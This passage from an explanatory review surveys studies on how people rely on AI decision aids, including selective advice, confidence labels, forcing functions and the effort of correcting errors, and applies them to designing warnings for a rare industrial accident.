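| Rated as high risk among defendants who kept the terms | 53% | 38% | 23% |
| Rated as low risk among defendants who broke them | 36% | 42% | 51% |

Selective advice gave the best accuracy of the three, partly because people paid more attention to it. In another group that received advice at random times, people who got less advice tended to follow it more closely.

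But people with selective advice also missed more of the defendants who broke the terms, who made up about a third of all defendants. Per 100 defendants, people with selective advice had about 3 more misses and 10 fewer false alarms than people with constant advice. That is an improvement only if a miss is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. For the manager deciding on a $1,000 precaution against a $10 million accident, a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

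A designer could train the second model to reduce expected losses instead of errors, but the data would be hard to find. Noti and Chen trained theirs on 6,250 past estimates. The same number of cases with a 1 in 10,000 hazard would probably contain no accident, leaving the model no examples to learn from of people overlooking one. Withholding advice is also risky, because users may take silence as a sign that all is well.

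Designers can still use the finding that people follow scarce advice more closely. A plant could remove routine messages from the screen, which would make warnings stand out without suppressing any of them.

### Comparing a person's own decisions

Decision aids can also improve judgments without giving advice. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, asked 643 people to estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates. Some saw a model's estimate for each apartment. Others compared pairs of apartments that an algorithm had picked because the participant had ranked the two differently from most people.

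The model's advice brought estimates about $105,000 closer to the true price on average, and reviewing the chosen pairs of apartments brought them about $33,000 closer. Reviewing apartments one by one or in random pairs did not significantly improve estimates. Both successful methods also made different people's estimates more alike. Telling people that their ranking was unusual made no detectable difference, so the improvement probably came from the comparison itself. The main drawback was that reviewing pairs took longer than reviewing single apartments.

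A decision aid can check a manager's choices for consistency without a record of correct answers, which makes this method attractive for disasters that have hardly ever happened. For example, it might remind him that in March he refused to spend $1,000 to guard against a 1 in 1,000 risk, but in June he spent $1,000 to guard against a 1 in 20,000 risk of the same loss. He would then have to find a relevant difference or change his mind about one of the decisions. The system should choose these pairs by calculation rather than majority opinion, because most managers might ignore both risks. But the reminder can't guarantee a good decision, since he could become consistent by refusing both precautions.

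### How sure the system is

Designers often attach a confidence level to each recommendation. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles. After each attempt, the participants saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles.

People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence label fitted the answer, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, but by only 2 points when the label was misleading. People tended to follow wrong answers given with high confidence and reject right answers given with low confidence.

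The researchers call the fitting labels "calibrated", but calibration can only be judged over many cases, and a user can't tell whether a single label fits. The labels fit on eight puzzles and misled on seven, so they were a poor guide, yet people relied on them. The study is good evidence that stated confidence influences people, but it had no group without labels, so it can't show that displaying confidence improves their decisions.

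For a rare hazard, a confidence label may be almost useless even if it is accurate. If the daily risk is 1 in 10,000, a system can justifiably attach "high confidence" to every all-clear, including one issued on the day of an accident. Confirming with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than that would take about 30,000 days without an accident.

Displaying doubts about the probability itself may be more useful. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) adapted the road-salting game to decisions about aid for alpaca farmers in Peru during cold weather. Participants saw the forecast as a pattern of dots, each representing an equal share of the probability. They became more cautious when the forecaster expressed low confidence, and also when the dots were more spread out.

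More caution is often right when a model's stated probability is tiny, because the model may be wrong. If a model estimates a risk of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 100, the overall probability is about 1 in 900, eleven times the model's figure. A user can't work this out from the words "low confidence", so the designer should include the chance of model error in the stated probability. Dot displays won't help much either, because a display in which each dot represents 5% can't show a smaller risk, and showing 1 in 10,000 would take 10,000 dots.

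### Making people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a user's routine, for example by delaying the advice or requiring the user to answer before seeing it. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such features reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Users gave the lowest ratings to the features that worked best, so a company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction may remove them.

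The results with language models are less encouraging. Ashktorab and colleagues asked 34 people to each write eight answers to employees' questions with a model's help. Forcing functions improved the writing overall but did not significantly reduce the damage when the model's text was false, though the sample was small enough to miss a moderate benefit. Some people who had written a correct answer added the model's text to it, even when the two conflicted. An engineer who did the same might record that a valve is open, then paste in the system's report that it is closed, without deciding which is right.

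Asking for a first judgment has a further problem when disasters are rare. The manager would enter "safe" every morning and soon do it without thinking. When a warning came, he would also have to contradict what he had just written. It might be better to make him record a fact, such as a pressure gauge reading, before he sees the advice. That would give him evidence to question the system, though Skitka's students often followed wrong instructions with accurate gauges in front of them.

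Making people more reluctant to follow advice can also make their answers less accurate. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which treated participants followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than others. They knew the AI was 85% accurate, while their own answers were right only about 25% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 2.7 points, to 78.2%.

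### The effort of disagreeing

People may also accept bad advice because correcting it is too much work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, though this tendency was weak. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

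Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any other factor measured, and sceptics caught more errors. A plant could therefore ask a sceptical engineer to review the system's all-clears. That engineer might be less suited to deciding whether to act on its warnings, since a sceptic may dismiss true warnings as well as false ones.

Accepting an imperfect suggestion can be reasonable. In *OmniScribble* (2026), a study of eight people who made animated sketches with an AI, participants seemed to correct its proposals when the improvement was worth the effort. That is sensible for a sketch, but at a plant, correcting a suggestion might mean filling in a form that takes ten minutes whether the error is trivial or disastrous, and a busy manager may not know which it is until he investigates.

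*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends making corrections easy and weighing the effort they take against a feature's benefits. For rare disasters, the designer should also consider which mistake is worse. For example, a user could order an inspection with one click but need a second person's agreement to dismiss a warning. This design deliberately favours caution, so the company should tell users about it and limit it to precautions that are a small burden compared with the loss from a disaster.

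### A design for a 1-in-10,000 hazard

In the earlier example, a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of a $10 million accident, and its system gives a warning before 99% of accidents and on 1% of safe days. A warning justifies a $2,000 inspection but not a $400,000 shutdown.

A warning would appear about four times a year. The screen would recommend an inspection and show the chance of an accident as about 1 in 100, roughly 50 times the level at which an inspection is worth its cost. It would also state that about 99 in 100 of these warnings are false alarms, and list the costs and the loss on which the recommendation is based. The warning would stay on until an engineer had inspected the plant.

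The owners and the safety regulator would agree on the threshold. The company would pay for inspections, about $7,400 a year, from a separate budget so that the manager never has to choose between an inspection and his own targets. He could order an inspection with one click, but would need a colleague's agreement to dismiss a warning. Every few months, the system would show him pairs of his past decisions that seem inconsistent.

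The days without a warning are harder to design for. If the system catches 99% of accidents, even a $50 valve check isn't worth making on those days. But the 99% figure is very uncertain, because the plant expects only one accident in 27 years. If the system catches less than about 95% of accidents, the check is worth making every day, assuming it would prevent the accident. Until the company has strong engineering evidence that the hit rate is higher, the manager should make the check and record the reading before he looks at the screen.

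The table lists the closest evidence for each feature.

| Feature | Closest test | How common the event was |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with a probability | Road salting | 10% or more per night |
| Risk as a multiple of the threshold | Odds ratios for extreme cold | 10% to 31% |
| Threshold based on costs, with warnings that stay on | Simulated warnings at Whakaari | Five eruptions in about a decade |
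| Few routine messages | Selective advice about defendants | About one in three |
| Pairs of past decisions | Apartment prices | No hazard |
| Gauge reading before advice | Writing with a language model | No hazard |
| Easy to inspect, harder to dismiss | Correcting emissions figures | No hazard |
| Separate budget for inspections | None | – |

None of these studies tested a feature at a risk of 1 in 10,000. The Whakaari study comes closest, but it was a simulation without users. Even after a warning, the manager's risk is only about 1 in 100. That is a tenth of the lowest risk on LeClerc's special-salt night, when most students who saw a probability did not take the precaution.

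Researchers could test much of the design without waiting for an accident. A manager at this plant would receive about 110 warnings in thirty years, fewer than the 120 nights that LeClerc's students played. An experiment could present them all in one session and record whether the manager still orders inspections after the first hundred false alarms. But it could not reproduce the three months of ordinary work between warnings.
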